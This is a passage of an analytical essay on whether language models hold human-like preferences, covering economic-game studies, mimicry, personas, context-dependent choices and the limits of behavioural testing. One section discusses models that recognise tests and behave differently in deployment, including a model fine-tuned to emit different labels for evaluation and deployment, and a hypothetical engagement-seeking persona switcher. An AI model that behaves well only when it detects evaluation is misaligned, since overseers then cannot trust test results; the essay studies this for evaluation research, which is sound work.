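Here $\alpha$ measures the player's dislike of keeping more than half, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ for risk) measures the dislike of keeping less. When the offer is below half, raising it by one percentage point reduces the player's share by one point but narrows the gap between the players by two. The player therefore prefers to raise the offer if $\alpha$ is greater than ½.

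Cook and colleagues report their estimates as logarithms. Converted back, $\alpha$ is about 1.5 for Phi 4 and 3.7 for OLMo 2. Most other models fall in between, but Maverick is far lower, at 0.17. The human figure, which Cook and colleagues take from a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi, is about 0.42. Every model whose $\beta$ they could estimate has a value above 1, compared with 0.49 for people. They conclude that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people typically are.

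The direction of this result for $\alpha$ is more secure than its size. The fitted model also includes a noise parameter $\lambda$, and the predicted offers depend only on $v(p)/\lambda$. As $p$ rises, this quantity has a slope of $(2\alpha-1)/\lambda$ below an even split and $-(1+2\beta)/\lambda$ above it. Two slopes can't determine three unknowns. Unless something else fixes $\lambda$, the same offers could come from a strong aversion to inequality with a lot of noise, or from a weaker aversion with less. But if offers become more frequent as they approach half from below, $\alpha$ must be greater than ½, which is still more than the human average. (Economists usually give $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the opposite meanings. If the human figures follow that convention they should change places, but both are below ½, so this conclusion survives.)

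Exceeding the human average does not make these preferences non-human. Under the formula, someone with an $\alpha$ of 0.42 would keep the whole pot, but many people in experiments share it. A model that always splits the pot evenly is therefore doing what many people do.

The stakes also differ. Participants in economic experiments usually take home the money they keep, whereas a model that gives away half of an imaginary pot loses nothing. Some of the extra generosity may reflect this difference rather than a stronger concern for fairness. The comparison would be better if people divided imaginary pots too.

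A comparison between a model and people would also have to give them the same role. Llama 4 Scout recommended an offer of roughly 1% of the pot when it advised the first player, but offered about 46% when the prompt addressed it as that player. People may also advise others to offer less than they would offer themselves. Researchers can't tell whether Scout's shift is peculiar to the model unless they test people in both roles.

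### Studies without a human group

Cook and colleagues could use existing human estimates, but many studies of model preferences have no human comparison, including those by Wang and colleagues and by Zhou and Ackerman. Buchanan and Foster did not test people either. All twelve of their models were risk averse, as people usually are, so the direction of the preference is human-like. Its strength varied across the models by a factor of nearly four, from a $\beta$ of 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3.

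A difference of that size can change decisions. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and another has 12% and 35%. Under the formula, the safer portfolio scores higher when $\beta$ is above about 0.0044, so Ministral leans towards it and Qwen leans towards the riskier one. Without data on people facing the same portfolios, we cannot tell which model is closer to a human investor.

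Borrowing a human estimate from another experiment would not solve the problem, because the models' own estimates depend on the wording. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same portfolios in a compact list, Ministral's $\beta$ fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, moving it from the most risk-averse model to the middle of the group. The small Llama model's $\beta$ fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, a factor of 60. It would be easy to find human studies that match one of these numbers and others that do not.

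Different beliefs can also make similar preferences look different. If a model refuses to cross a bridge that a person would cross, it may be more cautious, or it may think the bridge is weaker. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates these explanations by relating a model's decisions to the risk it perceives, whether or not that perception is accurate. A comparison with people would need to measure their beliefs in the same way.

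### Which people, and how close

The right comparison group depends on the claim. A company that wants to replace survey respondents with a model should compare it with the people it would otherwise survey. If the model will invest someone's savings, its risk preferences should be compared with that person's rather than the average citizen's. Claims about people in general need participants from many countries, since even average answers to social and political questions differ between countries.

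Researchers must also decide whether the model should resemble an individual or a population. If half of a group offer half the pot and the rest offer nothing, the average offer is 25% of the pot. A model that always offers 25% matches this average, even though nobody in the group makes that offer.

Let $m$ be the model's value on some measure, $h$ the value for the human group, and $\delta$ the margin, which is the largest difference that still counts as a match. Researchers should fix $\delta$ before anyone sees the results. The evidence supports a match if the whole confidence interval for $m - h$ lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small study may miss a large difference.

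No value of $\delta$ is universally correct. One reasonable choice is the typical difference between two groups of people we would call normal, such as investors in neighbouring countries. A much wider margin would let almost any model pass, while a much narrower one would exclude many people. The model's answers also have to be steady enough relative to the margin. If rewording the question shifts the small Llama model's answers by more than $\delta$, as it easily might, researchers can report a match for one wording but not for the model's attitude to risk in general.

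### The mimicry problem

Suppose a model passes such a comparison. If a person made the same choices, we would usually infer something about the person beyond the choices themselves. Someone who says "I can't face another spreadsheet" is probably bored, since people usually say such things because they are bored. But a language model may produce the same sentence because it has learned how people talk about spreadsheets.

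Researchers who study sentience in animals and machines have met this difficulty before. A hermit crab that tolerates stronger electric shocks before it abandons a good shell than a poor one gives some evidence that it weighs the shock against the shell, and it cannot have learned this behavior from written accounts of animals in pain. A language model's training text contains many such accounts, so the model can reproduce the signs of sentience whether or not it is sentient, even without intending to deceive anyone. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews call this the gaming problem. It applies equally to preferences, whatever one thinks about sentience.

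One of Phi 4's answers in the dictator game shows what copying might look like. Phi 4 justified offering 40% by noting that people commonly accept offers of around 40–50%. That is a good reason in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing. In Cook and colleagues' version of the dictator game, the first player loses nothing if the offer is refused, so the reason is irrelevant. The explanation may not describe what produced the offer, but it suggests that Phi 4 was recalling research on human generosity rather than weighing its own share against the other player's.

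Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested copying directly. They told GPT-4o and a Qwen model about two imaginary currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one version, people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, which suggests they like Tenits. In another, people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which suggests only that they like more money. The models then chose between a guaranteed amount in a single currency and a lottery that paid 10 units in one currency or the other.

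The models took the guaranteed amount more often when it was in the currency that people had chosen, and the effect was about equally strong in both versions. GPT-4o's written answers always treated the choices as a sign that people liked that currency. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that the models copied what people did without working out what it implied about their preferences.

Simulated participants followed the copied preference less often when doing so lowered their expected payout. In the version where people did favour one currency, 37.5% of simulated participants chose it when the choice didn't affect the expected payout, and 17.0% did when it halved the payout. A researcher who saw only these choices could reasonably report that the models prefer Tenits and will give up a limited amount of expected payout for them. Sensitivity to expected payout therefore does not rule out copying.

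In another experiment, the models read that people in a study were either loss averse, meaning that they gave losses more weight than equal gains, or the opposite. The models shifted in whichever direction they had read about, and did so by about the same amount whether the study had 10,583 participants or 43. Yechiam and Tarabeih then used abstracts of real papers that treat loss aversion as a bias. After an abstract reporting that people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains, GPT-4o weighed them 1.79 times as heavily. After one reporting a ratio of 1.07, its ratio was 1.04, close to the 1.09 it showed with no abstract.

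In the experiment with the abstracts, the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so a model that adopted the reported loss aversion was arguably following instructions. The currency experiments are better evidence because they did not include this instruction. But all of the experiments put the human choices in the prompt, so they cannot test whether models absorb preferences from training text in the same uncritical way, though this is plausible. Both models are also well behind current ones, which may reason more carefully about what a choice implies.

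A copied preference would still be real. People pick up tastes from their parents and friends, and a teenager who copied a friend's taste in music now prefers that music. If a model reliably chooses Tenits, it has a preference in the sense used here. But copying undermines the inference from a matching choice to everything that usually accompanies it in people, such as boredom or a willingness to make an effort.

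### The persona and the underlying model

It is also unclear whether these experiments measure the preferences of the underlying language model or those of the persona it presents. The model might express a persona's preferences without sharing them, just as a novelist can write a convincing miser without being one. Marks and colleagues think it makes more sense to attribute goals and values to the Assistant persona than to the underlying model.

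Much of the Assistant's behaviour fits this view. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as a human character would. Without the persona, the usual behaviour tends to disappear. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a conversation, it continued the text as if the request were part of a code file, instead of writing a poem. If preferences come and go with the Assistant, it is natural to say that they belong to the Assistant, and that a test of human-likeness tests that character.

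One of the researchers' experiments counts against this. They wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin and assign a probability problem about dice if it lands heads, or a script for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pattern held across 50 variants, which also swapped heads and tails, while the base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. The unfinished message was the user's, so the Assistant's preference had influenced text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing.

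The preference evidently extends beyond the Assistant's own lines. This does not show that the underlying model has goals of its own, because post-training may have spread the Assistant's preferences into nearby text.

Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the language model is like an alien actor that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no preferences of its own. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to present. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch personas whenever a user lost interest. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, even if every persona had thoroughly human-like preferences and none cared about engagement, and researchers who tested the personas one at a time would miss this.

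### Preferences as the best interpretation of behaviour

According to interpretationism, there is no need to look for a hidden owner of the preference. Daniel Dennett's version starts from what he called the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. If the strategy works reliably over a wide range of behaviour, the thing has those beliefs and desires, and no further fact about its insides could show otherwise. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to language models in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*

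The view has a lot in its favour. We attribute preferences to friends and dogs based on what they do, without examining their brains, and it would be odd to demand more of a language model. Someone who assumes that ChatGPT wants to help can predict its replies to a very wide range of requests. The view also makes the mimicry problem less serious, because a model that copied human choices in every possible situation, including all their consequences for later behaviour, would have human preferences. The copying in the currency experiment matters only because it makes the models choose differently from someone who understood the evidence.

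Different parts of a model's behaviour can support different interpretations. Llama 4 Scout's own offers alone would suggest that it wants equal shares, while its advice alone would suggest that it wants as much money as possible for the player. An interpretationist can sensibly reply that Scout wants to do whatever its role calls for, which covers both cases. But that is not a preference for equality, so the fact that people also like equal shares is little evidence that Scout's preference is human-like.

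Carlsmith also thinks that likeness should be judged by behaviour, but does not rely on interpretationism. Human behaviour comes from a complicated mix of processes too, so finding such a mix inside a model does not make it alien. On this view, it also matters little if the model's circuits work differently from a brain's. We should instead compare the overall pattern of the model's behaviour with a human-like alternative. Carlsmith adds that people who treat a model's bizarre behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence of strange motives should also count the many unfamiliar situations in which it behaves normally.

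It seems right to call a model's preferences human-like if it makes the choices and trade-offs a person would, and if those preferences affect its later conduct as a person's would, whatever its circuits look like. But Carlsmith finds it plausible that a full understanding of current models would reveal quite strange motivations that affect their behavior on many realistic inputs. The causes of a preference therefore still matter as evidence of how a model would choose in untested cases. A model that avoids dull work because it has learned to shorten its answers may make the same choices, in every experiment so far, as one that has learned to imitate bored people. A dull task with a short answer could distinguish them, because only the imitator would have a reason to refuse it.

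## Why results in tested contexts do not settle the others

A model may rank the same two options differently in different contexts. For example, it might favour one country over another when answering a bare question but reverse its choice when drafting a Reddit post. Experiments have found many such shifts, so it is risky to assume that a result from one context holds in another. There is also a logical argument that some risk remains even for a model whose choices have never shifted.

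### The same question in five settings

Checks on the robustness of model preferences usually change the wording of the question, the order of the options, or the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead changed the task the model was doing when it chose. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, chose between the same options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. They also answered the question with no writing task. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing A or B, and together they made more than 1.2 million choices.

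The first experiment compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and the other two were democracy and life expectancy. For each model, trait and pair of contexts, the researchers tested whether the model's choices differed between the two contexts by more than chance. They did in 37% of 300 combinations, whereas chance alone would produce about 5%. The researchers also ran the usual checks on Llama 3.3 70B. Paraphrasing the question made a significant difference in 10% of comparisons and changing the temperature did in 5%, compared with 37% for changing the writing task.

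These percentages measure how often a shift was detectable, and many of the shifts were small. The gap in average rank between Global North and Global South countries moved by 1.9 places on matters of taste, but only by 0.4 on democracy and life expectancy.

The second experiment fitted utilities to choices among 50 outcomes, much as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The overall ranking was similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, after correction for multiple comparisons. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

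Trade-offs also shifted. Trhlik and colleagues treated the ratio of two outcomes' utilities as an exchange rate and compared its largest and smallest values across the five contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest. For money against human lives, it was typically about 1.9 times the smallest. Part of this variation is probably noise, because taking the largest and smallest of five estimates exaggerates any scatter, and a ratio can change greatly when one of the utilities is close to zero. Near-zero utilities do not cause the same problem for the changes in rank.

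The bare question also affects how models respond, so we can't assume that it reveals what a model really prefers and that the writing tasks distort this. It led models to reason in a formal, heavily hedged style. Its rankings differed more from those in other contexts than the rankings from any other context except the Reddit post. All five models also leaned further towards the Global North on the bare question than they did on average.

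Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's own preferences change or only its guess about what the user wants to read. A person hired to write someone else's Reddit post would also adapt to the audience, so these shifts are not evidence of anything non-human. But they mean that an exchange rate measured with a bare question may be wrong by a factor of two or more when the model is writing a news article.

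### A preference that one line of text reversed

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) found a larger shift more or less by accident in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, which tested whether models favour themselves over their competitors. They gave each model two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of good words like "love" and bad words like "hate", then asked it to write one of the names after each word. A model with no preference would answer in its own favour about half the time.

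On the public chat websites, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude all strongly favoured themselves. GPT-4o's preference disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with three times as many queries through OpenAI's programming interface, which lets software send requests directly to the model.

Lehr and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o lacked information about which model it was. The website appears to give GPT-4o hidden instructions that begin by identifying it as ChatGPT, but the programming interface does not add them. When the researchers asked GPT-4o which version of Claude it was, it replied that it was Claude 2.0. They then added one line stating the model's identity, sometimes truly and sometimes falsely.

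| Context | Answers favouring GPT over Gemini | Answers favouring GPT over Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Public website | 98.4% | 90.1% |
| Programming interface, no identity given | 52.7% | 51.3% |
| Told that it is ChatGPT | 94.3% | 91.2% |
| Told that it is the competitor | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The effect also appeared when the line named a made-up model, Kingo. But Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no clear preference between Gemini and GPT after the researchers told it that it was GPT.

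Testing GPT-4o only on the website would suggest that it prefers GPT, while testing it only through the programming interface would suggest that it has no favourite. Each conclusion would be right for the context tested. The results in all four rows of the table fit a single rule, that the model favours whatever it takes itself to be. People also favour themselves, so the preference is human-like in that respect. It would be surprising if one sentence shifted a person's self-regard to a rival, but Lehr and colleagues note that nobody could properly run that experiment on people.

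They had wanted a larger sample and had no reason to think the interface mattered. A list made in advance of contexts worth testing could easily have left out the interface.

### Two hypotheses with the same test results

As before, let $T$ be the set of tested contexts and $X$ the set of all possible ones, and let $u$ be a context in $X$ that nobody has tested. Consider two hypotheses about a model:

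- $H_1$: the model has human-like preferences in every context, including $u$.
- $H_2$: the model makes the same choices as under $H_1$ everywhere except in $u$, where it has a stable non-human preference.

As long as $T$ leaves out at least one context $u$, a pair of hypotheses like this exists, because we can take the choices that $H_1$ predicts and change them only at $u$. The data $D$ consist only of choices made in $T$, so their probability under a hypothesis depends only on what it predicts in those contexts. The two hypotheses make the same predictions for every context in $T$, so $P(D \mid H_1) = P(D \mid H_2)$.

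Bayes' rule, which relates the odds between two hypotheses before and after we see some data, then gives

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}.$$

The odds after testing equal the odds before it, however many tests there were.

The tests are still informative. Suppose we start with 60% confidence in $H_1$ and 3% in $H_2$, with the remaining 37% on hypotheses under which the model would make a non-human choice somewhere in $T$. If the tests find no such choice, they rule these hypotheses out, and our confidence in $H_1$ should rise to 60/63, or about 95%. But our confidence in $H_2$ should also rise, from 3% to about 5%, because $H_2$ predicted the same result. The odds of $H_1$ against $H_2$ remain 20 to 1.

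A single test in $u$ would separate the two hypotheses. But every context still untested would have its own version of $H_2$, and there are far too many contexts to test them all. Evidence other than choices, such as measurements of the model's internal workings, could also separate the hypotheses, because the second premise would no longer hold.

The result applies only to hypotheses that confine the non-human preference to untested contexts. If a model had such preferences in one context out of ten, tests in randomly chosen contexts would soon reveal one. Finding none in many such tests is therefore strong evidence against that possibility, but much weaker evidence against a preference that appears in very few contexts.

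### Grue and quus

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this argument famous with emeralds and an invented word, "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that a thing is grue if someone examines it before some future time $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every green emerald examined before $t$ is therefore also grue, so the observations up to then fit both the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue. For an emerald first examined after $t$, the first hypothesis predicts green and the second predicts blue.

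We can build the same kind of case for a language model. A team asks a model, in English, French and Hindi, whether to rescue five people or two. It always picks the five, and the team concludes that it prefers to save more lives. But suppose a model prefers "mewer" lives if it prefers more lives in English, French and Hindi and fewer lives in all other languages. Every answer so far fits this preference too. If the team asks in Welsh, a model that prefers more lives will rescue the five people and a model that prefers mewer lives will rescue the two.

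Following Goodman, we can't exclude "mewer" just because its definition refers to what the team has tried. Let "fore" mean fewer lives in the languages tried and more lives in all others. Someone who grew up using "mewer" and "fore" could define our phrase "more lives" as mewer in the languages tried and fore in the rest, and would think our phrase the contrived one. Each pair of terms can be defined from the other in the same way, so we can't use the form of the definitions to decide which pair to use for predictions.

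Saul Kripke's example comes from a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, and uses addition. Imagine that a person has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", or "quus", which gives the same results for numbers below 57 and gives 5 for anything else. For 68 + 57, addition gives 125 and quaddition gives 5. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that the person meant addition by "plus" all along. (Kripke sets out this argument without endorsing it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out.)

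This puzzle goes further than Goodman's because the sceptic allows the person perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about their own mind and behaviour, so the trouble is not a lack of evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Kripke considers several facts that might settle the matter and argues that none does. One is the person's disposition to answer with the sum. The sceptic replies that some numbers are too large for anyone to have a disposition to add them, and redefines quaddition so that it differs from addition only for those numbers.

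Most of Kripke's problem disappears for a model's preferences. A preference here is a disposition to choose, and a model accepts only a limited amount of input. For every context it can accept, the program and its weights fix how likely each choice is, whether or not anyone runs it. So there is a definite fact about what the model would choose in Welsh, and the team can learn it by asking. Goodman's problem of predicting the answer beforehand remains, but something like Kripke's problem comes back only if we want to know what goal the choices serve.

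### What complete behaviour leaves open

Knowing what the model would choose in every context would leave no grue-like hypotheses open, but it would still not determine the model's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even complete knowledge of behaviour is compatible with any goal.

They were interested in computers that infer what people want by watching what they do. People make systematic mistakes, so the computer has to work out two things at once. One is the reward function $R$, which gives a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person wants it. The other is the planner $p$, which turns that reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and all their errors. If $\pi$ is the complete behaviour, then a pair $(p, R)$ explains it whenever

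$$p(R) = \pi.$$

This is one equation with two unknowns, and it has a great many solutions. Define $-p$ as the planner that does with any reward function what $p$ would do with its opposite, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

Reversing the goal and the planner together leaves the behaviour unchanged. For a model that always rescues five people rather than two, there are at least these three explanations:

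| Explanation | Reward for saving five | Reward for saving two | How the model chooses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward | Five |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward | Five |
| No goal | 0 | 0 | Picks five regardless of reward | Five |

The same construction works for every choice in every context, so no further test could distinguish the three explanations. Under the first explanation, the model wants to save as many people as it can, while under the second it wants the opposite but always acts against that goal.

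The second explanation sounds absurd, and an obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Any pair that explains the behaviour already contains the behaviour, because a short program can apply $p$ to $R$ and get $\pi$. Another short program can start from $\pi$ and build any of the explanations in the table. So if $p_\pi$ is the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward,

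$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

for every pair $(p, R)$ that explains the behaviour, where $c$ is a small constant. The explanation without a goal is therefore among the simplest there are. The anti-rational one is too, and in general it costs almost nothing to reverse both the planner and the goal.

The account of people's goals and errors that we would accept is probably more complex than these. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The account would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the acceptable account is more complex, but they do not prove this part of their case. Their whole result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right account has the shortest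 code.

Yet people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. If someone loses at chess, we think they wanted to win and played badly. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that people could not have learned these "normative assumptions" from observation alone. Dennett's intentional stance includes one, because it starts by supposing that the thing being interpreted acts sensibly on its desires. That is a reasonable way to interpret a chatbot, but we are assuming it rather than learning it from the data.

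The three models in the table have the same preferences, in the sense used here, because they make the same choices. The difference between them would show if the models themselves changed. For example, a model that always gives blunt criticism might aim to be honest, or it might aim to please people and misjudge what they like to hear. Both explanations fit everything it has written. If its developers then improved its social judgment without changing its goal, a model that aimed to be honest would stay blunt, while one that aimed to please would start to flatter.

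### Models that may recognise a test

A language model can respond to signs that it is being tested, and models' answers sometimes include remarks that a request looks like a test. An emerald's colour does not depend on whether anyone examines it. The hypothesis that a model's preferences are human-like only in tests is therefore less far-fetched than the hypothesis that an emerald is green if examined and otherwise blue.

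Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, puts this into a theorem. A model's response may depend on the conversation so far and also on a signal $z$ that carries some information about whether the conversation is a test, such as a standard opening instruction. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees the model's behaviour only in a finite set of conversations.
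2. The possible models include some whose behaviour depends on $z$.
3. At least two possible models behave identically in all the evaluator's conversations and differently elsewhere.

The evaluator therefore cannot tell those two models apart by their behaviour in the test. The probability of any test conversation is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's moves and the model's responses, averaged over the signals that occur in tests. Both models give each response with the same probability, so any set of results is as likely from one model as from the other. When the two models differ in what they value, Santos-Grueiro calls this normative indistinguishability.

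The result depends almost entirely on the third assumption, that the two models agree throughout the test. If they do, the test cannot separate them, even if neither can recognise tests. This is the equal-likelihood argument in different notation. The signal gives us a reason to take the third assumption seriously. The models might differ even on the questions that the evaluator asked, when an ordinary user asks them and the signal is missing, whereas if tests carried no signal, the models could differ only in conversations that the evaluator left out. Asking more questions in the same recognisable format would not help to separate them.

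A simulated example shows how much results in testing and real use can differ. Two programs cross a grid containing deadly lava tiles. Guardrails always mark the bridge in the test version, but only half the time in the version representing real use. One program always avoids the lava, and the other takes a risky shortcut when it detects few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, they failed at almost the same rate, 0.009% and 0.008%. In simulated real use, the first program failed 0.024% of the time and the second failed 48.4% of the time.

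Santos-Grueiro also trained a small Llama model on about 1,500 examples to output one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. It did so perfectly on new questions. When paraphrases replaced the original instructions, it gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and about two-thirds of its answers contained no valid label. The model had learned to react to particular wording rather than to recognise tests in general. Because the training examples explicitly taught the model to respond differently in the two cases, the experiment shows only that a language model can learn such behaviour, not how often ordinary training would produce it.

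The theorem comes with a more encouraging companion. Let $I$ be the amount of information that everything the model sees carries about whether it is in a test. Then the total variation distance $V$ between the model's responses in tests and in use, which runs from 0 to 1, satisfies

$$V \le \sqrt{2I}.$$

For example, if $I$ is 0.005 (in natural units), the difference can be at most 0.1. An evaluator who makes tests closely resemble real use therefore limits how differently the model can behave overall. This limit applies to the general pattern of responses, and a finite set of realistic tests could still miss a rare context that matters.

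Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers only evidence from behaviour. It applies equally to a model that strategically behaves well in tests and to one whose good behaviour merely depends on some accidental feature of the tests. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that well-behaved models are deceiving anyone, or that testing is useless.

### The same could be said of people

Nobody has tested their friends in every context either. A friend who has been kind for twenty years might turn cruel in a situation that has never come up, and that hypothesis predicts the twenty years of kindness as well as the hypothesis that the friend would stay kind. If we trust friends anyway, one may ask why we should hold models to a higher standard.

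We see our friends in only some situations too, so language models are not uniquely unknowable. But we know more about people in advance. Before we meet a particular friend, we have seen or read about many people in a huge range of situations, including war, poverty and sudden wealth. The friend has a body and upbringing similar to theirs, so what we know about them helps us predict how the friend would act in situations we have never seen the friend in. Much less of this knowledge carries over to a language model. Its training on human text is some reason to expect human-like choices, but few people would have guessed from this that one line of instructions would shift a chatbot's self-preference to its competitor.

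Models are in some ways easier to study than people. A researcher can put the same model in a thousand situations in one afternoon without it remembering the earlier ones, and the results hold for every identical copy in the same contexts. We could therefore have better evidence about a model in its tested contexts than about most people we trust, but worse grounds for predicting what it would do outside them.

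If a friend turned out to have a bizarre preference, that would only widen the range of preferences found among humans. A model's preference can fall outside that range, so the claim that a model has no non-human preferences could be false in a way that the same claim about a person almost never could.

### Whether the argument abolishes induction

Another objection is that the argument proves too much. If data can't favour "more" over "mewer", they can't favour "emeralds are green" over "emeralds are grue" either, and we would have no reason to expect bread to nourish us tomorrow. We plainly do have such a reason, so something must be wrong with the argument.

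But the argument shows only that the test results do not shift the odds between the two hypotheses. We can still start with odds that strongly favour one of them, as everyone does. The argument would rule out induction only if we had to start with even odds, and none of its premises requires that.

Goodman thought it hopeless to demand a general justification of induction, and asked instead how we choose the words we generalise with. His answer was that when two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, we choose the one whose words are better entrenched, meaning that people have used those words, or others that pick out the same things, in many more past predictions. We therefore choose "green" over "grue", which has no such history. This describes what we do but does not guarantee that the next emerald will be green.

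Goodman's answer gives mixed results for language models. "Prefers more lives" has a long record as a description of people but a short one as a description of language models. Trhlik and colleagues point out that the coherent preferences Mazeika and colleagues found persisted in translation into seven languages, which gives some reason to expect the same in an eighth. The broad order of outcomes also held across five settings, but the exchange rates did not, and GPT-4o's preference for itself did not persist when the interface changed. It therefore seems reasonable to expect a model that would rather cure a disease than start a nuclear war to keep that preference in an untested context. The same confidence about how many dollars it would trade for a life is not justified.

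### Simpler hypotheses

The most natural reason for favouring "more" over "mewer" is that "more" is simpler. "The model prefers more lives" is a shorter rule than "the model prefers more lives except in Welsh", and simpler hypotheses arguably deserve more credence from the start. Few people would give the two rules equal odds, and the equal-likelihood argument doesn't require them to.

Simplicity is a less reliable guide to models than it seems. A rule's length depends on the language we write it in, and its length in English is weak evidence of what training favours. Santos-Grueiro replies that the small Llama model learned its two-sided rule through ordinary fine-tuning on a modest number of examples, so training does not reliably exclude such rules. That is a fair point, but training may still rarely produce them when the examples don't require them. Simplicity is misleading when we try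 to infer the goals behind complete behaviour, because the explanation without a goal is the simplest or close to it.

Someone can be right to dismiss every particular exception proposed to a rule and still have no good reason to be sure that the rule has no exceptions. Suppose that a hypothesis loses half its initial credence for every extra bit needed to write it down, and that naming one exceptional context takes 20 bits. The hypothesis that the rule holds everywhere except in Welsh then starts out about a million times less credible than the rule with no exceptions. But 20 bits can name about a million different contexts, so the hypotheses with one exception, added together, start out about as credible as the rule with none. These numbers are invented, and what should set the starting odds for a real model is a separate question.

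## Why testing every context is infeasible

In principle, a team could rule out every exception to a rule by testing the model in all of its finitely many contexts. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and its context window limits how many it can read at once. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a window of $L$ tokens, the number of possible inputs is

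$$\sum_{k=1}^{L} V^k.$$

Because this number is finite, Rice's theorem does not directly apply. According to the theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The proof depends on programs that may run forever. A model with fixed weights does a limited amount of computation for each token, so checking all of its finitely many inputs would eventually end.

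Even short inputs are too numerous to test exhaustively. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the size that some current models use, gives $128{,}000^{10} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{51}$ inputs of exactly ten tokens, or seven to eight English words. If a billion computers had each tested a billion of these inputs every second since the Big Bang, they would have covered fewer than one in a million billion. Researchers can score each token in a vocabulary on its own, but each token added to the input multiplies the work by 128,000.

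Most of these inputs are gibberish, but testing only those that make sense would still be infeasible. If only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would be $10^{100}$ texts of a hundred tokens (about a paragraph). Leaving out the gibberish would also risk missing some preferences, because some of the images that models strongly prefer look like noise to people.

### What a clean record can rule out

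Researchers therefore have to test a sample. Suppose a team randomly draws $n$ contexts from those in which people use a model, and finds no non-human preference in any of them. Let $p$ be the share of such contexts in which the model has one. Each test then has a probability of $1-p$ of coming out clean, and if the tests are independent, the probability that all of them do is $(1-p)^n$. The team can reject any value of $p$ that makes this probability less than 5%. The largest value it cannot reject satisfies

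$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is approximately $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Medical researchers use it when no patient in a trial had a particular side effect, because that does not show that the treatment never causes it, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* points out.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the rate | Cases this allows in a billion conversations |
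|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 |

These figures are rates that the tests could not rule out, rather than predictions. After 3,000 clean tests, the true rate could be one in a thousand, but it could also be zero.

A different method gives a similar result. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a program that has run for a time $t_0$ without failing, and an observer who started with no opinion about how often it fails. For this observer, the probability that it will run for a further time $t$ without failing is

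$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

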